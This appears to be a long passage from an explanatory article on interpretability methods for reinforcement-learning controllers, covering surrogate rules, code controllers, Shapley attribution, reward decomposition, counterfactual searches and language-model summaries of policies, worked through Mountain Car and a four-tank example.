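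Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks with continuous actions. The table compares it with an ordinary tree and with Cubist, an older program that also puts linear formulas in its rules but tests one variable at a time. Percentages give the surrogate's reward as a share of the original policy's. The number in brackets is the surrogate's size, roughly how many numbers and tests a reader would have to go through.

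| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
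| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's rule sets are the smallest of the three on every task, and they usually perform about as well as the best alternative. For Mountain Car, the pendulums and Swimmer, a patient person could read the whole model.

For HalfCheetah, by contrast, the surrogate contains 3,215 numbers and tests, too many for anyone to read to find out why a leg moved. Smaller versions perform much worse. A single split reduces the size to about 100 but the reward to 18%, and three levels of splits give a size of 478 and half the reward. The full six levels reach 78% in the main comparison and 84% in the detailed results, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion. Six language models rated ORCAID's rules as more interpretable than the trees on most tasks, but not on this one. The method therefore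 gives short explanations when there are few variables, but already fails to do so for a simple simulated runner with 17 state variables and six torques.

The results also show that a small error on single actions does not guarantee similar behaviour. On Inverted Double Pendulum, in which a cart balances two poles joined end to end, ORCAID and Cubist had the same mean squared error, 0.012. ORCAID's rules earned slightly more reward than the original policy, while Cubist's earned 69% of the policy's reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the tree's error was about a tenth larger than ORCAID's, yet the tree earned 17% of the original policy's reward, while ORCAID's rules earned 89%.

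Part of the reason is that the average ignores the direction and timing of errors. Two surrogates for Mountain Car that miss every push by 0.1 would both have a mean squared error of 0.01. If the first always errs to the right, its errors add 0.0015 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.015 to the velocity over 100 steps, ignoring the resulting change in gravity's effect on the car. If the second errs to the left and right at random, its errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a velocity error of about 0.0015. In a balancing task, one bad push at the wrong moment can also end the run while barely changing an average over thousands of states.

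Reward isn't a perfect check either. A surrogate that earns 103% of the policy's reward must be acting differently from the policy. It may control the machine well and still misrepresent how the policy behaves, so a careful test would compare the actions, the reward and the path the machine takes.

### Two formulas for one push

The two rules that ORCAID found for a Mountain Car policy are short enough to work through by hand. Here x is the position and v is the velocity:

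Rule 1: push = 0.8x + 0.4

Rule 2: push = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

The units need checking first. In the earlier example, the car was at −0.55 with a velocity of −0.01. If these numbers go straight into the formulas, the second rule gives −1.23, which is beyond full throttle, and the first gives −0.04, which is hardly a push at all. The formulas make much more sense with scaled variables. The Farama Foundation's environment limits the position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity to between −0.07 and 0.07, so the scaled values are:

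x = (−0.55 + 1.2) / 1.8 = 0.36

v = (−0.01 + 0.07) / 0.14 = 0.43

The first rule now gives a push of 0.69 to the right, and the second gives −0.90, a hard push to the left. (If the program took its limits from the recorded states instead, the answers would probably change little. With positions from −1.0 to 0.45 and velocities from −0.05 to 0.06, for example, they are 0.65 and −0.90.)

With scaled variables, the first formula never falls below 0.4 and the second never rises above −0.3, so the first rule always pushes right and the second always pushes left. The observer is asking about a push to the left, so the second rule is the relevant one. The observed push of −0.8 came from an invented run, not from the policy that ORCAID copied, so the match with it is not evidence for ORCAID.

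In words, the first rule might be "In some situations the car pushes right, and it pushes harder the farther right it is," and the second might be "In all other situations it pushes left, and it pushes harder the farther left it is and the faster it is moving right."

Both sentences match the formulas, but "some situations" leaves out the most important part, which is when each rule applies. The formulas only set how hard the car pushes. The conditions that select a rule determine when the car changes direction, including when it backs up. Those conditions are slanted lines on a chart of position and velocity, which are easier to draw than to describe in a sentence. They also affect the wording. If the second rule only applies when the car is rolling left, "the faster it is moving right" should be "the more slowly it is rolling left".

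The sentences also leave out the amounts. Under the second rule, a car that is 0.1 farther left pushes only 0.03 harder. Someone who reads "harder the farther left it is" could easily imagine a much stronger effect.

It is tempting to go further and split the push of −0.90 into causes. In the scaled formula, the position contributes +0.22, the velocity −0.21 and the constant −0.9. This seems to show that the car's position made it push less to the left. But the same rule in the original units is:

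push = 0.33 × position − 3.57 × velocity − 0.75

Now the position contributes −0.18 and the velocity +0.04. Both versions give −0.90, but the contributions of position and velocity have changed sign because each version measures them from a different zero point. The statement that the car pushed left "because of its position" therefore depends on the version used, unless it names the position used for comparison, while a statement about how the push would change if the car were somewhere else is the same in both versions.

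Neither rule gives a purpose, because the formulas don't include the flag, the hill or the reward. Someone who knows the task can add that the car is gathering speed, but that reason comes from knowledge of the hill. A language model with only the two rules in its prompt could just as easily give the false explanation about overshooting the flag.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret a two-region model of Swimmer by adding purposes that are not in its rules. From the variables with the largest weights in the condition, they conclude that one region covers a folded body, possibly in its power stroke, and the other an extended body in its recovery stroke. They describe the torques in the second region as negative, but this can't be true of the whole region. A swimmer with every variable at the middle of its scaled range falls in the second region, where the formula gives a first torque of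 about +0.35. Short rules make this kind of mistake easy to find. The stroke interpretation may still fit most of the movement, but someone would have to check it against recorded runs.

### Controllers written as code

Rules distilled from a network never exactly match it. Readable code that controls the machine directly avoids this problem. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had language models write such controllers for video games with discrete actions and for ten MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions.

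For the continuous tasks, they divided the work. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a sample of what happened under random actions and wrote a list of named terms, each a short calculation from the state or the time. A random search then found the weights that turned these terms into torques, using only the reward. For HalfCheetah, the list had 14 terms, including the height and tilt of the body, the forward speed, the sum of the back leg's joint angles, and two regular rhythms that could time the strides. Each of the six torques is a weighted sum of all 14, cut off at the limits of the motor:

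torque = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + … + w₁₄ × term₁₄

The controller ran 212.55 metres in 1,000 steps, about 4.25 metres per second. In Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's experiment, a language model wrote whole controllers in code, and these performed worse than reinforcement learning on the same task. Using a search to set the weights may have helped, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. Ahmed and colleagues did not run a matched comparison with reinforcement learning on the MuJoCo tasks, so it is unclear how much the readable form reduces performance.

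The weights support at least one general explanation of the controller: "It adjusts to how its body is moving, more than it follows a fixed beat." The program rescales every term to a similar spread, so the weights are roughly comparable in size. The larger ones mostly belong to terms for the body's current posture and motion, while the rhythms have smaller weights. Because this explanation comes from the controller's own weights, it describes the controller itself rather than a surrogate.

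A single torque is still hard to explain. The controller has 6 × 14 = 84 weights, and each torque is the sum of 14 contributions, many of which partly cancel. Some terms also combine joints, so "the back leg is bent" could refer to the thigh, the shin or the foot. The names of the terms can also mislead. The controllers for Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, travelled only 1.46 and 3.12 metres in 1,000 steps because those tasks also reward staying upright, but a reader who saw a term for forward speed might expect them to walk.

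The comments in the code do not explain the finished controller either, because the language model wrote them before the search chose the weights and was never given the result. According to a comment in the HalfCheetah program, forward speed drives the reward. This is true of the task, but the comment cannot explain how the controller uses that speed, which depends on the weights chosen later.

Code for discrete actions is easier to understand just by reading it. The Pong program, written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, estimates the ball's height five time steps ahead and moves the paddle if it is more than four pixels away. Anyone who can read a little Python can see both the rule and the reason for it. However, one comment wrongly describes the paddle as holding the centre when there is no ball. The line below it only keeps the paddle where it is.

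## Explaining an action by its consequences and alternatives

Surrogate rules can describe when the car in Mountain Car pushes left, but not what the push is for. Explaining its purpose requires evidence about what follows from the push and what would have followed from a different one. Knowing which sensor readings the push depended on also helps. Researchers can measure all of these, then use a template or a language model to put the results into words.

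### Dividing a push among the sensor readings

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2, so any two parties can pass a vote but none can pass it alone. A party's Shapley value is the average difference it makes on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Each party turns a failing vote into a passing one in a third of the orders, so all three get a credit of 1/3 despite their different numbers of seats.

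To explain an action, the method treats the sensor readings as the players and the action as the result:

credit of a reading = average over all orders of (f with the reading − f without it)

Here f is the average action when only the readings that have already joined are known. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual action and the controller's average action, so every contribution has the same starting point. The surrogate formulas for Mountain Car lacked a common starting point.

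The credits can still mislead. Suppose a Mountain Car controller uses only the direction of travel, pushing left at 0.8 when the car rolls left and right at 0.8 when it rolls right. The car spends half its steps rolling each way, so the average push is 0. But near position −0.55, the car rolls left in 75% of the recorded steps, because it starts out slowly there and comes back fast. The average push there is −0.4, even though the controller ignores position.

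The car is now at position −0.55 and rolling left. Adding the position first moves the average from 0 to −0.4, and adding the velocity then moves it to −0.8. Adding the velocity first moves the average all the way to −0.8, and adding the position then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes −0.2 to the position and −0.6 to the velocity. A language model could fairly translate this as "a quarter of the push was due to the car's position", but the controller never uses the position.

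The error comes from filling in the missing velocity with values that usually occur at that position. A program can instead draw the velocity from the whole record, regardless of position, which gives the position a credit of 0 and the velocity −0.8. But it may then test the network on combinations that never occur, such as a car at the far left edge moving left at top speed, where the output may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues describe both options, and their method, SVERL, uses the combinations that occur in practice.

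They also separate three things that such credits might explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome it achieves, and a prediction of that outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that credits for a value function explain only the prediction, and have no relation to how the agent behaves or performs. If a user asks why the car pushed left, a program should divide credit for the push, not for the predicted return.

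Computation is another problem, because HalfCheetah's 17 state numbers form 131,072 subsets and each needs its own average. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the agent's behaviour from a subset of the state numbers and another to estimate the credits for any state. This spreads the computation over many explanations, but the explanations then contain the networks' errors. Their behaviour explanations divide up the probability of an action, which suits agents that choose among named actions. For a continuous controller, the method can divide up the torque instead, but HalfCheetah has six torques, so a single step produces 17 × 6 = 102 credits, and someone still has to choose which few to mention.

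LangXRL, an earlier system presented in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), removes whole objects instead of single readings. It works out how a decision would change if the agent had not observed a particular object, collects these influences in a graph and translates the graph into sentences. Users can test an explanation by editing what the agent observed and watching how its behaviour changes. In a study with seven developers and seven end users, developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with a baseline method. Teams of a person and an agent also did 25.1% better in a driving task and 16.9% better in combat in the game StarCraft II. Units in StarCraft II act on named commands, so at least that result is weak evidence about continuous control.

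### Splitting the expected reward

Attribution says what a push depended on, but the user may want to know what it leads to. The action value Q estimates that, but as a single number, so the reasons for it are hidden. A program can split it by the kind of reward and by the time at which each reward arrives. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, a system that answers questions about trained controllers, write both splits as a double sum:

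Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The index k runs over the kinds of reward and t over the time steps.

Take a Mountain Car run that reaches the flag after 80 steps at full throttle, with a discount factor of 0.99. The flag pays 100 and each step costs 0.1. The two parts are:

flag: 100 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 44.8

effort: −0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁷⁹) = −5.5

Q is therefore about 39.2. The effort term splits into −3.3 for the first 40 steps and −2.2 for the next 40. A template could turn this into "The car loses 5.5 in reward to effort, most of it early, to gain 44.8 from reaching the flag."

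Suppose the car makes one wrong push and then follows its policy again, which delays its arrival by two steps. The table compares this with longer mistakes. The delays in the table are assumed, except in the last row, where the car pushes right for the whole episode and never arrives.

| What the car does | Flag | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its policy | 44.8 | −5.5 | 39.2 |
| One wrong push, arrives 2 steps late | 43.9 | −5.6 | 38.2 |
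| A series of wrong pushes, arrives 40 steps late | 29.9 | −7.0 | 22.9 |
| Pushes right throughout | 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |

One wrong push changes the total by only about 1, or 2.5%. Pushing right throughout loses about 49, which is a much better reflection of why the car has to back up, so a useful contrast has to cover a sequence of actions. (SVERL's explanations of outcomes face the same difficulty, because they hide readings from the agent in one state and leave it fully informed everywhere else.)

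The split can also help explain why the car pushes at 0.8 and not 0.7. Suppose it pushes at 0.8 throughout and arrives after 80 steps, while pushing at 0.7 would take 82. The stronger push loses 0.8 more reward to effort, but reaching the flag two steps sooner gains 0.9. A good answer would be "It pushes at 0.8 because the earlier arrival is worth slightly more than the extra effort." If the gentler push delayed arrival by only one step, the extra effort would outweigh the benefit of arriving earlier.

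*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses the split by kind of reward to compare pairs of actions. When there are many kinds, the method looks for the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. For example, if an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages that add up to 6, the explanation names the 5 and the 3 and leaves out the 1. It also lists enough disadvantages to show that the 5 alone would not outweigh them.

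They tried this on Lunar Lander, where a rocket must land on a pad. Their version has four discrete actions, one for each engine and one for doing nothing. They split the reward into eight parts, including penalties for crashing and using fuel, and several shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning. When the agent fired its main engine near the ground, the shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad dominated the choice, and the crash penalty hardly affected it. Saying that the agent fired to avoid crashing would therefore have sounded plausible but misrepresented its estimates.

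The method depends on those estimates being correct for each part, not just in total. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an existing algorithm, HRA, fails at this because it learns each part as if the agent were maximizing only that part. In a small grid world, an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall. Its estimates for that action included both the treasure and gold that it could collect later, but it never collected either. An explanation based on these estimates would include rewards that the agent never collects. The researchers' own algorithm fixes this by updating every part according to the action that the agent as a whole would take next.

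Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split Q by time instead. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. The expected rewards at each step do not:

up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

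down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

They retrained agents for Atari games, which have discrete actions, to predict each of the next 40 rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing now with doing nothing. Firing brought the predicted reward slightly sooner, and the predictions after that were the same. This small difference resembles the problem with one wrong push, but here it is correct, because the agent can fire a moment later.

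In the Mountain Car example, 40 steps would not be enough to reach the flag. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping steps for longer tasks, so that 40 outputs could cover 80 steps in pairs, with some loss of precision about timing. But even a perfect split of Q over time would show only that effort comes before the flag. The left slope earns no reward, so it does not appear in any part of Q, and an explanation of why the car goes there has to describe states as well.

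### Following an alternative forward

One way to get those states is to simulate them. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed this in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, for an agent that crosses a grid with four discrete moves while avoiding traps and a monster. Their method lets the user ask about a whole course of action, such as "Why don't you go right until you reach a wall, and then up?" It works like this:

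1. The program adds a bonus to the agent's Q values for the moves that the user suggested. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. It simulates the original policy and the altered one for a set number of steps.
3. It converts the states and results into phrases, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".
4. It removes the consequences that both runs share and puts the rest into a template.

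This allows the sustained alternative that Mountain Car requires, such as pushing right for 40 steps. With continuous actions, the program doesn't need the bonus because it can set the push directly and hand control back afterwards. But someone still has to specify how hard the alternative push should be.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared sample explanations and tended to prefer ones that gave more information and ones about the agent's strategy rather than a single move. The researchers note that the best single move was usually obvious in this small grid, so people may have found explanations of it trivial. Contrastive explanations, which leave out what the two courses of action share, may not help readers more than complete ones. In the user study of *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations, which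 were never worse, at least when they were of a reasonable size.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues used a graph of causes instead of a full simulation. A person draws arrows between variables, and a program learns during training how strongly each action affects them. In StarCraft II, the graph links building supply depots to having more units, which it links to destroying more enemy units. To keep explanations short, they include only the start and end of such a chain.

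In Mountain Car, pushing left makes the car roll left faster and climb higher on the left slope, so it comes back with more speed, climbs higher on the right slope and eventually reaches the flag. Leaving out the middle steps gives "The car pushes left to roll left faster, because the goal is to get higher on the right", which sounds like a mistake. Readers need more of the intermediate steps when the reason for an action lies farther ahead.

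The method also learns separate equations for each named action, so a continuous torque has no equation of its own. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walker with continuous actions, the learned equations correctly predicted the agent's next action about 57% of the time, compared with up to 95% for StarCraft II. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle continuous actions accurately.

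### Finding better insulin doses

With continuous actions there are infinitely many alternatives, so a program needs some way to choose which one to show. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the observed one while changing it as little as possible. They measure the change as:

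D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here aₜ is the original action, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by the original action makes D a sum of relative changes. That is reasonable for insulin, where an extra 0.01 units matters more on top of a small dose than a large one, but it is less suitable for the car. If δ is 0.01, reversing a push from −0.8 to 0.8 contributes 1.6 / 0.81, or about 2, while changing from no push to a barely noticeable 0.02 contributes 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. A search that uses this measure would therefore penalize adding a gentle push to a coasting car about as much as reversing a hard push.

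The main example is a controller that sets insulin doses every three minutes for people with type 1 diabetes. In one observed hour, the controller received a reward of 12.8. An alternative sequence of slightly different doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the observed one, received 13.7. It also met a clinical constraint of giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

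The program trains a new policy rather than searching for each alternative separately. It uses TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to maximise the reward minus a weight times D, and applies the distance penalty at the end of each run. To enforce a constraint, it lets a fixed rule choose the actions in the restricted states, then returns control to the new policy. Because training balances reward against distance, it can produce an alternative that is no better than the original, so the researchers counted how often it produced a better one.

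On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous throttle settings, at least one alternative beat the original run in 81% of test cases. With three different strengths of gravity, the figure was 82%. Rerunning the original policy without its usual exploration beat the original run in 61% and 50% of cases, respectively. This should make users cautious, because a better result often needed no new strategy. Success also depended heavily on the constraint. When the rocket had to switch off its engines at low sideways speeds, the success rate fell to 31% with ordinary gravity, well below that of the original policy.

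For insulin, the new policies found better alternatives more often than the original policy did, with or without the constraints. Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), puts the success rate across both tasks at "over 50–80%" of test cases. Without constraints, the new policy gained more reward per unit of change than the original in 67% of cases for a single simulated patient and 86% for several. These tests were small, with 18 runs for insulin and 12 for Lunar Lander, though the researchers repeated each experiment seven times.

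All the test runs were 20 steps long, which can be a serious limitation when the reason for an action lies further ahead. Suppose the method examined only the first 20 steps of the Mountain Car run, in which the car pushes left at 0.8. Those pushes incur a penalty of 20 × 0.1 × 0.8² = 1.28 and bring no reward, because the flag is still 60 steps away. The method would wrongly identify not pushing as the best alternative. A longer window would fix this example, but according to AIhub's summary, feedback for a whole run may be too coarse for long tasks.

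A search for a better sequence of actions returns doses or throttle settings, which someone still has to turn into a sentence such as "A slightly larger dose in the first 15 minutes would have kept glucose in range." That sentence identifies an improvement, which is useful for finding mistakes, but it doesn't answer "Why this dose?" If the controller already acted as well as possible, there is no improvement to find, so a program has to simulate a worse action to explain a good one.

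### Asking about four water tanks

TalkToAgent combines attribution, split rewards and simulated alternatives, and it produces text. Kim and colleagues tested it on a standard control problem with continuous actions. Two pumps feed four connected tanks, and water drains from the two upper tanks into the two lower ones. Every 20 seconds the controller sets each pump's voltage, between 0.1 and 10, to bring the lower tanks to their target levels. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one can disturb the other. Sometimes a level has to move away from its target before reaching it, like the car backing away from the flag.

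Five language-model agents, all running GPT-4.1 by default, divide up the work:

- The coordinator reads the user's question, selects a tool and fills in its settings, such as the time and the voltages.
- The coder writes Python when a question needs it, either to split the reward into parts or to create an alternative controller.
- The evaluator checks whether the alternative controller does what the user asked for.
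- The debugger reads any error and tells the coder how to fix it.
- The explainer receives the resulting charts, along with a description of the tanks, and writes the answer.

A simulator, rather than the language models, calculates what would happen to the water. For attribution, the program uses DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. For consequences, it runs the simulator and splits the reward into parts for each lower tank and for abrupt changes in voltage. For alternatives, it can hold the voltages at chosen values for a period, make the controller more or less cautious, or run a new controller written in code.

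The researchers wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. The coordinator selected the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included sample questions, and 96.6% without them. Most of its mistakes involved requests like "keep the same action", which fit more than one tool. It always filled in the settings correctly. These results only show that the system ran the right analysis, and the explainer could still have described that analysis wrongly.

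Writing alternative controllers was harder. The researchers made ten requests, such as replacing the policy with an on-off controller that switches each pump between two voltages. They repeated the set seven times and allowed up to ten attempts per request. With the debugger, the system needed fewer attempts and failed less often. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error. The evaluator caught some code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as failing to set a pump to 1.5 when a tank passed a certain level. The coder may only write simple rules, and the system refuses requests for more advanced controllers.

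Kim and colleagues evaluated the explanations themselves only qualitatively, by discussing examples. Some of those examples contain claims that the evidence doesn't support. In one, the system was asked which reading mattered most at 4,020 seconds. It correctly reported that the error in tank 2 contributed most to the voltage of pump 1, but added that the agent was adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2. The attribution shows that the voltage depended on that error, but not that the adjustment was meant to correct it or would do so.

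Another answer describes the controller as prioritising tank 2 at 4,000 seconds, because the penalty for tank 2 was the largest just after the action. But the penalty would also be large if tank 2 had started farther from its target. The reward gives both tanks the same weight, so the system would have to compare this action with one that favoured tank 1 to show a priority.

The clearest problem is in the answer to a user who asked whether doing the opposite of what the controller did would limit the initial wrong-way movement in tank 1. In the main text, the researchers say that it did so immediately but made the wrong-way movement in tank 2 worse. The system's full answer is instead that the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both tanks. The answer is right that control got worse overall, but it leaves out the one benefit the user asked about.

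### What "more conservative" means

Users don't always have a particular voltage in mind. They may ask what would have happened if the controller had been more conservative, and TalkToAgent turns such words into a number, α, for a smoothing formula:

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α × (original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

An α below 1 makes the action change more gradually, and an α above 1 makes it overreact. Suppose the controller raises a pump from 2 to 6 and keeps it there:

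| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| More conservative, α = 0.3 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| More aggressive, α = 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

In this case the formula matches ordinary usage fairly well. But suppose a tank is about to overflow and the controller cuts the pump voltage from 6 to 1. With α = 0.3, the voltages over the next three steps are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.7. A minute after the original controller cut the voltage to 1, the "conservative" one is still running the pump at nearly three times that. An operator who asked for more conservative control might well have wanted an earlier and firmer cut to keep the tank away from its limit.

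The formula also smooths voltages that the controller chose for the original water levels. Once the pumps behave differently, the levels change, and a real conservative controller would respond to the new levels. The simulation instead applies a delayed copy of the old commands, which may perform worse. If the system then reports that conservative control performs badly, the user could draw the wrong conclusion about caution in general. If the answer stated the rule, as in "if each voltage had moved only 30% of the way to the original setting at each step", the user could at least object to it.

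### When the consequence is not the reason

Explaining an action by its consequences requires a prediction. In Mountain Car, the claim that the car would stall under a steady push to the right from −0.5 depends on the strength of gravity. If the simulator used a gravity coefficient of 0.0019 instead of 0.0025, the same push would carry the car to the flag, and backing up would appear unnecessary. Engineers have a reliable simulator for a game, but for a real robot they may have only an approximate one, whose errors tend to build up over hundreds of steps.

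An estimate of Q avoids the simulation but has to be very accurate. In the example, the single wrong push lowered Q from 39.2 to 38.2, so a 3% error in one of these estimates could make the wrong push look better. Errors matter less for sustained alternatives, because the differences are larger. But Q only covers one free choice of action followed by the usual policy, so values for sustained alternatives have to come from a simulator or a separately trained estimate.

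Even if an explanation predicts an action's consequences perfectly, they may not be the reason the agent chose it. A deep Q-network estimates the value of every action and selects the highest, so differences in those estimates determine its choice. Controllers for continuous actions often work differently. TalkToAgent's tank controller was trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. After training, the first network turns water levels into voltages without using the value estimates. The simulated consequences describe what those voltages lead to, but the controller need not have predicted them.

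The Mountain Car policy's only inputs are position and velocity, so moving the flag to the left hill would not change its pushes. "It backs up in order to reach the flag" therefore correctly explains why training produced this behaviour, but the trained network doesn't respond to the flag's location. The tank controller, by contrast, receives the difference between each lower tank's level and its target. An engineer can change a target, keep the water levels the same, and see whether the voltages change. If they don't, the controller was not adjusting the pumps to meet that target, even if the simulated levels are consistent with that explanation.

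## Describing long behaviour and whole policies

Suppose a program correctly explains each of the 80 pushes in a Mountain Car run. The explanations start with "It pushed left because it was rolling left", repeated for a few dozen steps, and end with "It pushed right because it was rolling right". Readers have to work out for themselves that the pushes were meant to gather speed, because that is the purpose of the pushes as a group and not of any single push.

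The same gap is easier to see in text adventures. In *Zork*, the player picks up a lamp early on, earns nothing for it, and needs it much later to get through a dark place. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, use this example to argue that reasons for single steps leave out unrewarded preparation, such as the subgoal of having a light. Splitting the expected reward by time, as Towers and colleagues did, would show when the points arrive but not that the lamp made them possible.

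In robotics, the missing context is often something that happened earlier. *HELM* (2026) examines 200 long runs by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls the continuous movements of a simulated arm. The arm failed in 83 of them. One type of failure was an action that conflicted with a subgoal completed more than eight steps earlier, such as trying to open a drawer that was already open. Reaching for the handle can look sensible to someone who hasn't seen the earlier steps.

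Logs are hard to read in full because they are long. *Foresight* (2026) lists robot benchmarks whose episodes average between 253 and 1,484 steps. Even a complete log of one run may not show what a policy usually does. Logs still need to be condensed when language models are used. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of how these models handle computer system logs, concludes that the most effective methods do not summarise raw logs directly.

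### From single reasons to a chain

Peng and colleagues built HEX-RL, an agent that gives both short and long explanations. It plays text games with discrete commands such as "take egg", and stores what it learns about the world as a knowledge graph of three-part facts such as "tree, in, forest". Its network gives each fact an attention weight, which sets how much that fact contributes to the choice of command. A template puts the facts with the largest weights into words.

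When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, the explanation is that the egg is interactable. This is true, but it applies to most things a player can pick up. (A large weight also doesn't prove that the fact decided the action. Someone would have to remove the fact and see whether the command changes.)

For longer explanations, the trained agent plays hundreds more games, and a program filters the recorded steps:

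1. It calculates how often one step occurs in games that contain another. Every game with "open egg" also has "take egg", so the program treats taking the egg as preparation for opening it. It works backwards from the end of the game to build the likeliest chain of such steps.
2. A language model trained on transcripts of human players keeps the links that a person would be likely to make.
3. A final rule keeps steps that share an object or a place, and steps with a reward or an extreme value estimate.

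Counting which steps occur together can make a habit look like preparation. If the agent opened a mailbox at the start of every game, every game with "open egg" would also contain "open mailbox", so the first step could look like preparation for the second. The later filters might remove that link, since the two steps share no object. Peng and colleagues found that the explanations failed mostly when many different routes led to the same end state. This is normal for a moving body, which never repeats a run exactly, so someone would have to divide the movement into named segments before counting could start.

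Readers rated the long explanations significantly higher than the step-by-step ones for making sense of the agent's actions in light of its goal. The two scored about the same on the other measures, such as readability. The agent played poorly, averaging about 28% of the maximum score over nine games, so many of the long explanations describe progress towards a goal it never reached.

### Summarising a policy in prose

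HEX-RL explains steps within a game. SySLLM, from Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, describes what a policy does in general, using a language model as the writer. A conference version, *From Actions to Words* (2026), extends the way it handles long logs. The method has five steps:

1. Two captioning functions turn each observation and each action into text, such as "facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward".
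2. The agent plays a number of episodes, and the program logs the captions with the reward and the episode number.
3. A prompt combines general instructions, a description of the task, the log and the required form of the answer.
4. If the log is too long for the model, the program splits it, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries. It can repeat this in as many layers as necessary.
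5. The model writes several candidate summaries (ten in the 2025 version), and the program chooses one.

To choose, the program converts each candidate into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It averages these lists, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and returns the one in the middle of the ranking. Candidates close to the average tend to be general and distant ones more specific, so the middle one is a compromise. The program doesn't merge the candidates, although the researchers describe the result as a consensus. It selects a typical candidate without checking whether it is correct, so if eight of the ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably does too.

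All the tests used discrete actions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries. Seven of the agents played in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and each log covered 50 episodes. In the Unlock task, where the agent must open a locked door, one agent saw a 7 × 7 area, another saw only 3 × 3, and a third acted at random. The summaries describe three recognisably different agents: the one with the 7 × 7 view turns towards the nearest key or door, the one with the 3 × 3 view follows the wall on its right, and the random one toggles doors for no reason.

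Two more agents played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Each agent's log covered only five episodes. The model summarised each episode separately, then combined the summaries. It described the trained agent as good at gathering wood, stone and water and at making basic tools, but poor at more advanced achievements.

Some claims can be checked against the agents' records. According to its summary, the agent with the wide view finishes Unlock in 15 to 25 steps on average, and the true average was 20. The same sentence describes its rewards as nearly maximal, but they averaged 0.73, where a very quick success earns close to 1, and the agent failed in 7% of episodes. A program could have computed these figures and given them to the model.

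Another claim is that the agent in the Lava Gap task consistently jumps the gap. Agents can't jump in MiniGrid, and this one walks through an opening in a strip of lava. "Jumps" may only be the researchers' shorthand, but the evidence they list, a 100% success rate and a short average episode, would be the same whether the agent jumped or walked.

### Agreement, preference and recognition

Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into individual claims. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and the experts accepted 84% of the claims in SySLLM's summaries, with partial matches counted as half.

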